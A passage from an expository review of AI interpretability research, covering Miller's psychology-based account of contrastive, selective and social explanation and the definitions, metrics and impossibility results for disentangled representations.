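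Krishnan's advice is also little help when understanding is itself the goal. A company that wants fair loan decisions can measure whether they are fair. But Thurstone wanted to know what his factors were, and the biologists who studied fruit-fly embryos wanted to know how genes interact in developing organs. They had no separate goal to measure instead, because a representation that none of them could read would have taught them very little.

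## Miller's account of how people explain, and what it implies for representations (2017–2019)

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher left open what makes one explanation more understandable than another. Psychologists had been running experiments on that question for decades, but AI researchers had mostly overlooked their work. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for lessons that could help people build explainable systems.

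### A definition with an observer in it

Miller defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition he takes from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). Here "decision" means any output of an AI system, including the category it assigns to a picture.

Miller's definition treats interpretability as a degree, so models don't have to be sorted into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. The degree depends on the observer, so the same model can have a high value for one person and a low value for another. The values would differ for the geneticist and the patient in the cancer example, and the definition gives no way to average them. The observer also has to understand the cause of the output. Someone who has learned from long experience to guess a model's outputs, without knowing what produces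 them, has not understood it in this sense. Miller does not say how to measure the degree.

Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows that a decision is good but need not show how the system reached it. A bank could justify refusing a loan by pointing out that the applicant later went bankrupt, even if its model had refused her because of a typing error.

Miller's main complaint is that researchers mostly rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. The people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) compare these researchers to programmers who design software for themselves, whom the software designer Alan Cooper describes in a book as "inmates running the asylum".

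To check this, they reviewed the 23 works on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They set aside one that was itself a review of psychology, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic. Of those 17, eleven cited no relevant research on how people explain, four cited some, one built its algorithm on such research, and they could not classify the last. Fourteen presented something testable, but only four tested it with data from human behaviour.

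Miller and colleagues call this a light survey, and it is small. Researchers can also pay attention to readers without citing psychology. A paper by Ribeiro and colleagues scored zero for its citations, though they had worked out what people wanted from an explanation through a series of their own experiments.

### Why this rather than that

According to Miller, the most important result in this literature is that people usually want to know why something happened rather than something else they expected or had in mind. He calls this alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that equally well.

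The term comes from the philosopher of science Peter Lipton. Miller also cites Zachary Lipton, who wrote about the meanings of interpretability, and refers to both by surname. Peter Lipton says that to answer such a question, we should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This is often easier than giving a full explanation, because we can leave out everything the two cases share.

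Miller illustrates the rule with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of small animals using a simplified table.

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

In Miller's imagined dialogue, a person asks why the program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The number of legs would not explain why another image was labelled a fly instead of a beetle. Flies and beetles differ in the table only in their number of eyes, so the explanation would have to cite the eyes.

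The person then asks why the program inferred eight legs instead of six. This foil concerns a feature, so the program highlights the legs it counted in the image. When the person asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training examples. The person then points out that an octopus can have eight legs too. The table doesn't cover this, so the program can only reply that its function is to classify arthropods. All four answers are about the same image, but each would be a bad answer to the other three questions.

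Chin-Parker and Cantelon tested whether people explain categories by contrasting them with each other. They asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. The participants who described the robots mentioned significantly more features. Those who explained picked out the features that separated one category from another.

The experiment supports the contrastive account for classification, a task many AI systems also perform. It doesn't show that every why-question has a foil, and the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some don't. In their view, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but also ask about plain facts out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world.

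### Which causes people choose

A foil usually leaves more than one possible answer. The table lists four differences between a spider and a beetle, but the program mentioned only the legs. Miller's second finding is that people expect explanations to be selective like this, and that they select causes in predictable, biased ways.

In the best-known experiment, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read that a Mr Jones had died when a truck, driven by a teenager on drugs, hit his car. In one version, he had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other, he took his normal route but left a little early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence that began "if only". They tended to undo whichever detail was unusual in their version, the route or the early departure. Other participants, who imagined being the teenager's relatives,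 more often undid something the teenager had done.

The story is only a few paragraphs long, yet a later diagram of it by the psychologist Denis Hilton contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. People chose among these by looking for what was abnormal, and their choices also depended on whose side they were on. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that people did not simply mentally undo the least probable event.

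Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people explain an event by using background knowledge to decide which conditions were abnormal, then citing those. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals were a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. In their experiments, what people knew about the world changed how informative they found the evidence about an event, and these changes predicted which causes they named.

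People also favour deliberate actions when they explain events. In an experiment by Girotto and colleagues, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. Three things outside his control had delayed him, and so had his own decision to stop at a bar. When participants imagined how things could have turned out differently, they overwhelmingly changed his decision to stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

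### Causes and probabilities

Miller summarizes his third finding as "probabilities probably don't matter", but immediately adds that truth and likelihood do. More narrowly, he claims that a statistic is a poor explanation unless it comes with a cause. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. He also claims that people do not always prefer the most probable explanation.

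In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested how strongly people prefer explanations with fewer causes. She gave 48 students questionnaires about an alien with two symptoms. Some students read that one disease caused both symptoms and that two other diseases caused one each. She didn't tell them how common the diseases were, and asked which explanation was most satisfying. Of this group, 96% chose the single disease. The remaining students compared two diseases that each caused both symptoms, one present in about 50 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other in about 73, and 92% chose the more common one.

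This first experiment does not show that people ignore probability. If each disease affects one alien in ten, independently of the others, an alien has a 10% chance of having one particular disease and a 1% chance of having two particular diseases. The simpler explanation is then also more probable, and 39% of the students who chose it said that it seemed more likely.

Lombrozo's later experiments set simplicity against probability by making the pair of diseases more likely than the single disease. Participants then needed disproportionately strong evidence to give up the simpler explanation, and those who kept it overestimated how common the single disease was. But participants could overcome this preference when the probabilities clearly favoured the pair.

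Later research suggests that the preference for simple explanations is less fixed than it first appeared. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether people use simplicity to judge how probable an explanation is when they are unsure of the probabilities. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports on 544 adults who each compared a simple and a complex explanation. They strongly preferred the simple one when it accounted for two independent effects, but only modestly when the alternative was two causes that jointly produced one effect. With another arrangement of causes, they preferred the complex explanation. A designer who always offers the explanation with the fewest causes is therefore relying on a preference that does not hold in every case.

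### Explaining to someone

Miller's fourth finding is that explaining is a social exchange. He relies mainly on Hilton, whose *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991) treats an explanation as part of a conversation, so the explanation should follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk. Roughly, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as is needed and no more, keep to the point, and be clear.

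*Attribution in conversational context* (Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people adjust an explanation to what the listener knows. As Miller describes the experiment, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. The report covered George himself and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a researcher posing as someone who knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought their listener did not know, so their explanations of the same event varied with the listener.

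Saying too much can also weaken the effect of the useful information. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student called David studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions in both directions. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random. The participants had evidently assumed that they were being told the facts for a reason.

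### From decisions to dimensions

Miller writes about how people explain single decisions in everyday life, and he does not apply his findings to learned representations. He comes closest when he suggests that a system should keep a second, more abstract model of its own decision-making, used only for explanation. This would give people a more readable model, but it would not change the original representation.

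The contrastive finding carries over most directly, at least when a model computes its answer from the representation in a linear last step. Let the code be the numbers z₁, …, zₙ, and let each label P have a score b_P + Σᵢ w_{P,i} zᵢ, where the b and w are constants learned in training. The model chooses the label with the highest score. The reason it chose P rather than Q is then the difference between two scores,

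(b_P − b_Q) + Σᵢ (w_{P,i} − w_{Q,i}) zᵢ.

Any dimension with the same weight for both labels drops out, just as the stinger does when we compare a spider with a beetle.

The codes for a shape's position show how this affects a reader. Suppose a program labels each image "right", "left" or "top", with scores of h, −h and v, where h and v are the shape's horizontal and vertical positions. For a shape at h = 1.1 and v = 0.5, "right" wins. Code A stores h and v, and code B stores the shape's position along the two diagonals. The table shows how much each stored number contributes to the winning margin.

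| | "Right" rather than "left" | "Right" rather than "top" |
|---|---|---|
| Code A | 2.2 from the first number | 1.1 from the first, −0.5 from the second |
| Code B | 1.6 from the first, 0.6 from the second | 0.6 from the second |

The answer to one question is shorter in code A, and the answer to the other is shorter in code B. A disentangled code keeps contrastive answers short as long as people ask about foils that differ in one generative factor. People usually ask about left and right, but that is a fact about people, so a researcher would have to collect their questions to know how often it holds.

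A short answer can also be unreadable. In code C, the answer to "why right rather than left?" involves only the shuffled first number, which is 2.10 here but −2.10 for a shape at h = 0.9, which is also on the right. Using "left" as the foil narrows the answer to the correct dimension, but the reader still doesn't know why its value indicates "right".

When several dimensions remain, the research on selection suggests which one a person would mention. If two dimensions support the chosen label, but one has an ordinary value and the other has a value found in one image out of eighty, most people would probably cite the unusual one. A program could rank dimensions this way, but only approximately, because what is rare in a dataset may be routine for the reader, as tumours are for a cancer specialist.

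People's preferences for explanations that cite recent events and deliberate actions mostly have no equivalent in representations, because the dimensions of a code do not occur in sequence and nobody intends them. The exception is a dimension that records something a person did. Miller suggests giving priority to features of that kind when a system explains a prediction.

Miller's point about causes does apply to two steps. Something in the image causes a dimension to take its value, and that value then affects the output. A researcher can test the first step by changing the image and the second by changing the value. Someone who knows only that a dimension tends to be high for pictures of spiders knows a pattern but not its cause, like the student who knows only that most people got 50%.

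The social finding is harder to apply to representations. A speaker can choose different causes for different listeners, but training fixes the code before anyone knows who will read it. We can still change how the code is described and how much of it a person sees. Tetlock and Boettger's result suggests that if only three of the 200 numbers encoding a face matter, showing someone all 200 would weaken the effect of those three. However, the participants in their experiment weren't reading representations.

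Some readers also have no foil. A biologist who asks what a dimension stands for wants to know what it does across all the data, not why it has one value rather than another, and Miller deliberately sets such general relationships aside. Her question is closer to the curiosity about plain facts that Van Bouwel and Weber describe. She could still use the answer to work out contrastive explanations herself. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) calls simplified models of a complex system a "do it yourself kit" that trained professionals can use to answer their own contrastive questions. A readable representation would be a similar kit. The paper adds that a kit seems more difficult than necessary for people who want only one explanation.

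### When people prefer a false explanation

Researchers who learn what people like in an explanation could use that knowledge to make false explanations more appealing. Zachary Lipton had warned about this, and one of Miller's remarks raises the same concern. Miller writes that when the aim is to win a person's trust, it may be better to give "a less likely explanation that is more convincing" if the explainer wants that person to act in some positive way. He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals, because the listener wanted to understand the decision.

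This remark fits badly with the rest of Miller's account. By the definition he adopts, a person who believes a false explanation does not understand the cause of the decision, so the system has become more trusted but not more interpretable. He also recommends Grice's rules, which forbid saying what one believes to be untrue. Elsewhere in the survey, he says that a good explanation has to be true or likely, though this alone does not make it good.

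Selection is easier to defend, because telling someone that an animal has eight legs, and leaving out its eyes and wings, is incomplete but true. Leaving things out can still limit how well the listener understands. Miller reports an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. Explanations that were both accurate and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, but took more effort than they thought worthwhile.

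The danger for representations is greatest when someone names a dimension. Suppose a person looks at a few images and decides that the first number of code B means "how far to the right". The name is simple and familiar, and the sign of the number gives the correct side in 75% of images. But the number measures position along a diagonal, so its sign is wrong whenever the shape is to the right of the centre but even further below it. Someone who likes simple explanations could easily accept the name anyway. The mistake would show up if they had to predict the number for new images, but not if they were only asked whether the name makes sense.

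Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls an explanation real if it is faithful to how the system computes its predictions, and interpretable if the person affected by the decision can understand it. An explanation could therefore have either property without the other. Miller's four findings are about interpretability, so a researcher needs other evidence to show that an explanation is real.

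Researchers also disagree about how much a theory of explanation should depend on psychology. Miller and colleagues advise AI researchers to drop the old theory that an explanation is a deduction from laws and facts, because psychologists no longer accept it as a model of how people explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher later applied that theory to neural networks. The two positions are compatible if Miller and colleagues are describing the explanations people give each other, while Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher are defining what counts as an explanation.

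### Evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) later criticized a use of explanations that his own survey had encouraged. He argues that systems that recommend an answer and then explain it often fail to improve people's decisions. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and sometimes led them to accept more of them. Another study he cites found that people could feel they understood an explanation that contained no useful information.

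Miller now describes the way systems normally use contrastive explanation as a form of persuasion. A system that answers "why A rather than B?" gives reasons for A and against B, which doesn't help a person who suspects B is correct to make the case for it. Miller still thinks good explanations are contrastive, selected, causal and interactive, but he wants the person to choose the hypotheses and the machine to provide evidence for and against each one. He calls this approach evaluative AI.

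His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor examine any of them before she makes the diagnosis herself. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this based on the "weight of evidence". This is usually the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false, so positive values support the hypothesis and negative values count against it. People who used this version made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They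 were also slightly more likely to rely too little on the machine when it was right than people who received recommendations.

The approach requires more effort from the reader. Miller doubts that it will reduce mental effort and admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise considers the extra effort worthwhile mainly for important decisions made by people who are accountable for them and have time to explore the options.

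It also makes the representation matter more. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to images, including pictures of skin cancer, by weighing evidence from concepts, which are properties that a person can recognise and name. A doctor can dispute the claim that an irregular border supports melanoma because she can look at the border. If the same evidence came from a dimension like the first number of code C, she could not check it against the patient, even if its weight were exactly right.

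## Disentanglement defined and measured without a reader, 2013–2019

In the same years, most researchers who wanted better representations started from the data rather than, as Miller did, from the person who asks for an explanation. They hoped that a code that separated the generative factors would also be easy to understand, and they tried to define that separation precisely enough for a computer to measure.

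### From a list of assumptions to a training objective

When Bengio and colleagues published their review in a journal in 2013, disentanglement was a goal with no mathematical definition. They listed general assumptions about the world that might help a learner find the factors. These included the assumptions that what a model learns about one factor mostly holds regardless of the others, that only a few factors matter for any one example, and that the relations between factors are usually simple.

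One item on the list is the assumption that examples of different categories tend to form separate clusters in the data. Humans may have named the categories they did because their brains discovered these clusters and their cultures passed on the names. If so, a code that follows the statistics of the data should often represent things people have words for. The review mentions this explanation of naming only as an idea that fits the assumption, and it doesn't discuss how names differ between cultures.

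Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, built a training objective around the assumption that factors vary independently. They modified the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder reads an image x and gives a mean and a spread for each dimension of the code z, so its output is a probability distribution, q(z|x). The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and tries to reproduce the image. Training maximises the average over all images of

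E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. It is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over codes drawn from q(z|x).

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It compares the encoder's distribution for this image with a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, in which the dimensions are independent and each is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the divergence is zero for every image, the encoder gives the same output for all of them, so the code contains no information about the image. The number β sets how heavily training penalises the divergence, and equals 1 in an ordinary VAE.

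Averaged over the images, the divergence splits into two parts,

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first part is the information the code carries about the image. The second is the distance between the prior and q(z), the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A larger β therefore limits how much the code can store and also pushes its dimensions to be independent, because they are independent in the prior. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a network under both pressures would find the most efficient code, and that for data produced by independent factors, this code would have one factor per dimension. *β-VAE*'s successor, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), also treats β as a limit on the code's capacity.

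In the model's code for celebrity photographs, changing one number turned the head, changing another altered the emotion, and changing a third altered the hairstyle. On pictures of chairs, the model found dimensions for width and leg style, although nobody had labelled either. But Higgins and colleagues describe another dimension of the celebrity code as a transition from an elderly man to a younger woman, so a reader needs two concepts, age and gender, to describe that one dimension. A high β also made the reconstructions lose fine detail.

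The argument for a large β does not explain why training would favour one code for a shape's position over a rotated version of it. Code A stores the horizontal position h and the vertical position v, and code B stores the position along the two diagonals. If the encoder gives both dimensions the same spread, the divergence depends on the means only through the sum of their squares, which is h² + v² for both codes. If the decoder can also undo the rotation, the objective has the same value for both codes whatever β is. Higgins and colleagues themselves warn that independent dimensions need not line up with the generative factors. If training does favour code A, something in the model or the data other than β must be responsible.

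Before training began, people picked the prior and set β, which was 5 for the chairs and 250 for the celebrities. With some labelled data, a researcher could choose β by a disentanglement score. Without labels, Higgins and colleagues recommend visual inspection, in which a person looks at the pictures and judges whether each dimension makes sense.

To compute their score, the experimenter picks a factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from the absolute differences between the paired codes, averaged over many pairs. With code A, a shared h makes the first difference zero, so the classifier is always right. With code B, the two differences are equal whichever factor is shared, so the classifier does no better than chance. Code C, which keeps v but shuffles intervals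 of h, scores as well as code A. Higgins and colleagues say the score measures interpretability as well as independence, because the classifier is simple. But they also assume from the start that the factors are interpretable.

### A definition by symmetry

Higgins, Amos and colleagues proposed what they call the first formal definition of disentanglement in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They thought "generative factor" was too vague to build on, so they started from what physicists call symmetries, transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone.

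Their example is an object on a grid that can step left, right, up or down and change colour in steps around a circle of hues. If it leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the other. Suppose there are six columns, six rows and six colours. The moves, recolourings and their combinations form a group, which roughly means that one can carry out any two in succession and undo any of them. This group G splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and recolourings, written G = G₁ × G₂ × G₃. Transformations from different parts give the same result in any order.

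Let f be the function that turns a state of the world w into its code, and let Z be the space of codes. The representation is disentangled with respect to the split G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation g in G also acts on the codes.
2. f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every g and w, so transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code.
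3. Z divides into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ such that the transformations in Gᵢ change only Zᵢ.

For the grid, one such code gives each property two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Changing a property by one step moves its point 60 degrees around the circle. An object in column 1 has (0.5, 0.87) as its first pair. When it moves to column 2, that pair becomes (−0.5, 0.87) and the other four numbers stay the same. Recolouring the object changes only the last pair. This code also meets the stricter definition of a linear disentangled representation, because rotating a point around a circle is a linear operation.

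The definition settles some old disputes. It allows a factor to occupy several dimensions, as here, and rules out separate codes for an object's rotation about three axes in space. If someone turns a book by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another, it ends up facing a different way than if they had reversed the order, so the group of rotations does not split into three independent parts.

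However, all three codes for the shape satisfy the definition. Code B does because the subspaces need not line up with the individual numbers. A horizontal move changes code B along one slanted line and a vertical move changes it along another, and Higgins and colleagues explicitly allow any rotation of the position axes. Code C does because the definition doesn't restrict how a transformation acts within its own subspace, so the first number can jump around as long as vertical moves don't change it.

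The definition also requires somebody to choose the split, because a group can have several. On the grid, one could replace "step right" and "recolour" with "step right" and "step right while recolouring". These also generate independent parts of the group, and the matching code would store the colour and the difference between column and colour. The columns can be split further, since jumping three columns changes only whether the column number is odd or even, and jumping two changes only its remainder after division by three. Hardly anyone would describe an object's position by these two remainders. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this kind of split with a cycle of four, but a cycle of four does not split this way, whereas a cycle of six does.

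Higgins and colleagues call the split into position and colour natural, and for the rest of the paper they assume that a useful split is given. They expect a learner to discover it by acting in the world and seeing what stays the same. Until a learner can do this, a person has to supply the split. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) goes further, claiming in its title that learning such representations is impossible without acting in the world.

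### Scoring a code against known factors

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, wanted to replace "subjective visual evaluation by a human arbiter" with numbers. Their method needs data with known generative factors. They train a predictor to recover each factor from the code, then check which dimensions of the code the predictor relied on.

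Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j, and let K be the number of factors. For a linear predictor, Rᵢⱼ is the absolute size of a weight. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' splits that use dimension i. Dividing each importance by the total for its dimension gives Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ. The score of dimension i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

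which is 1 minus the entropy of its shares. It equals 1 if the dimension matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The score of the whole code is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each dimension's total importance.

To recover the factors from code A, the predictor copies each number. For code B, with numbers b₁ and b₂, it needs h = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and v = (b₁ − b₂)/√2. All four weights have size 0.71, so each dimension has a share of one half for each factor, and Dᵢ = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0. For code C, a random forest can divide the first number into intervals and learn which part of the horizontal line each interval came from. The following table assumes the forest has enough data to do this without stray splits.

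| | Share for h | Share for v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A, first number | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Code A, second number | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code B, first number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Code B, second number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Code C, first number | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Code C, second number | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Codes A and C therefore score 1, and code B scores 0. A linear predictor could not undo the shuffle, and would explain at most about a tenth of the variance in h no matter how the remaining intervals are arranged. This failure would barely change the disentanglement score, which depends on how a dimension's importance is divided between factors, not on how accurate the predictions are. Eastwood and Williams report the prediction error separately, as informativeness. They also report completeness, which is high when each factor is captured by a single dimension.

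Eastwood and Williams tested the framework on 200,000 images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and in its amounts of red, green and blue. With the linear predictor, an ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and a β-VAE with β = 6 scored 0.66. With random forests, the scores were 0.86 and 0.90. Changing the predictor therefore affected the scores much more than raising β did. Human judgment still played a role, because they chose β partly by looking at the pictures to see how well the factors seemed to separate.

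A person also chose the axes. Designers often describe colour by hue, saturation and brightness. A code with one dimension for each of these would contain all the information about the teapot's colour but score badly against red, green and blue. Eastwood and Williams also say that the rotation problem of factor analysis makes the disentanglement score invalid when factors with a spherically symmetric distribution combine linearly to produce the data. Codes A and B come close to this case.

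*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to using entropy. It argues that a dimension should score high if it captures one factor well and all the others equally poorly, but its counterexample scores only 0.6. A dimension with a share of 0.8 for one factor and 0.02 for each of ten others also scores 0.60, because the small shares add entropy.

### Information and interventions

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap, which uses no predictor. For each factor, it takes the two dimensions that carry the most information about that factor and divides the difference between the two amounts by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors. Code A scores 1, and code B scores 0 because its two numbers are equally informative about h and equally informative about v. Code C again scores 1, apart from rounding,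 because shuffling intervals loses no information.

This score compares the dimensions for each factor but does not check whether one dimension encodes several factors. Suppose a code has two dimensions. The first stores an object's column and row, each from 0 to 9, as the two digits of one number, and the second is always zero. Both factors get the largest possible gap, although the first dimension contains all the information. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this problem with simple data and excludes from its experiments the cases where one dimension held all the information.

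Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, measured what happens when someone intervenes on the factors. In the notation of Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, the measure for a factor Gᵢ and a dimension Mⱼ is

d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, G₋ᵢ = g₋ᵢ)) ).

Here "do" means setting a factor by intervention, G₋ᵢ stands for all the other factors, and d is a distance, originally the difference between two means. The score is the largest distance over all values of the other factors, averaged over the values of Gᵢ. A code is disentangled if every dimension has some factor Gᵢ for which this score is zero.

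Suppose we fix h at 1.1. The first number of code A is then 1.1 whatever happens to v. The first number of code B averages 0.78 but rises to 2.19 if we force v to be 2, so v still affects it. The first number of code C does not change. The advantage of this approach is that factors can count as separate even if they are correlated in the data, as long as someone could change one without the other. For example, size and position might be correlated because photographers tend to put large objects in the middle. Suter and colleagues show how to estimate the measure from labelled data without intervening, but the researcher first has to decide which properties can be set separately and label them.

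### Why the data alone cannot pick out the factors

All of these scores require someone who knows the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a learner cannot, in general, find the factors from unlabelled data alone.

Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent factors with a joint probability density. The theorem states that, for infinitely many one-to-one functions f, f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every factor. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, except perhaps on a set of probability zero.

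The shape's position gives the simplest case. Code B multiplies (h, v) by the matrix

M = (1/√2) [1 1; 1 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. As with rotated factors, the distribution stays the same, because h and v are independent standard normal variables and MMᵀ is the identity I. But M has no zero entries, so each number depends on both factors.

For factors with other distributions, the proof converts them to normal variables, mixes them and converts them back:

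1. Replace each factor by its percentile, uᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ), where Fᵢ is the factor's cumulative distribution function. The uᵢ are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard normal distribution. The results are independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply them by a matrix that, like M, has no zero entries and satisfies MMᵀ = I. They remain independent standard normal variables, but each now depends on all the factors.
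4. Undo step 2 and then step 1. Each component regains the distribution it started with.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 act on each component separately, so they cannot undo the mixing in step 3. By the chain rule, each derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is the entry Mᵢⱼ multiplied by nonzero slopes. Infinitely many matrices are suitable. With two factors, [cos θ sin θ; sin θ −cos θ] works for any angle θ that is not a multiple of 90 degrees, and θ = 45° gives code B.

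For example, if both positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the shape is at (0.864, 0.691), step 1 changes nothing, step 2 gives (1.10, 0.50), step 3 gives (1.13, 0.42) and step 4 gives (0.871, 0.664). This function maps the square of possible positions onto itself and keeps the positions evenly spread. A rotation alone would have turned the square into a diamond, which a learner could have detected.

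The same images could come from two different worlds. In the first, h and v are sampled and the image shows a shape at that position. In the second, the two numbers of code B are sampled and converted to a position, which determines the image. Both worlds produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a learner trained only on images cannot distinguish them. Code A is disentangled in the first world and entangled in the second, while the reverse is true of code B.

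Rohe and Zeng's proof that the Varimax rotation can recover heavy-tailed factors is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' proof. Rohe and Zeng assume that the factors combine linearly, whereas the function in Locatello and colleagues' proof is curved when the factors are not normal. Linearity is an example of an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs both an inductive bias in its model and data whose structure matches that bias. They do not claim that disentanglement is impossible in practice, since real data may well have such structure. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022), which uses the definition by symmetry, accepts their theoretical result.

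### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the biases in existing methods were good enough. They trained 12,600 models, using β-VAE and five related methods on seven sets of images, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed is a number that determines a network's random starting point and the other random events in training. Repeating the work on one graphics processor would take about two and a half years. They evaluated the models with six scores, including Eastwood and Williams's score and the mutual information gap.

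The scores depended heavily on the random seed. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%, with the other 41% due to the seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often beat a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength, and no method was consistently best.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise a lucky run. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of one in quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, and found no dependable pattern. They also picked the settings that had done best on one score and dataset and compared the resulting model with one chosen at random. The model with the selected settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when they changed only the seed, 59.3% when they changed the dataset, and 54.9% when they changed both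 the dataset and the score, which is only slightly better than chance. A person with labels could still pick out a good model, but these methods were meant to work without labels.

The scores agreed only partly. All except the modularity score were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. The mutual information gap and Eastwood and Williams's score agreed especially closely. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) says that nobody had explained why one score sometimes ran opposite to the others, or why scores meant for different properties should agree. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores differ systematically in how they estimate disentanglement. A claim that one code is more disentangled than another may therefore depend on the score and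 the dataset.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a second model learn from fewer examples, which had been a main reason for wanting disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues caution that the models they tested were often poorly disentangled, so better ones might give a different result. They name interpretability as another possible benefit but did not test it.

### What further assumptions can settle

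Mathematicians call a code identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from differences they have agreed to ignore. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connects the scores to three standards for which differences to ignore. The strictest allows only the order and signs of the dimensions to differ, and code A for the shape meets it. A looser standard also allows any invertible change to each factor separately, so code C meets it. A third allows any invertible linear mixing, so code B meets it.

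A proof of identifiability must assume more than independence to get past the impossibility theorem. Locatello and colleagues point to three promising sources of further assumptions: the order of events in time, examples known to share a factor, and a learner's own actions. For time-ordered data, they cite results from nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent signals that an unknown nonlinear function has mixed.

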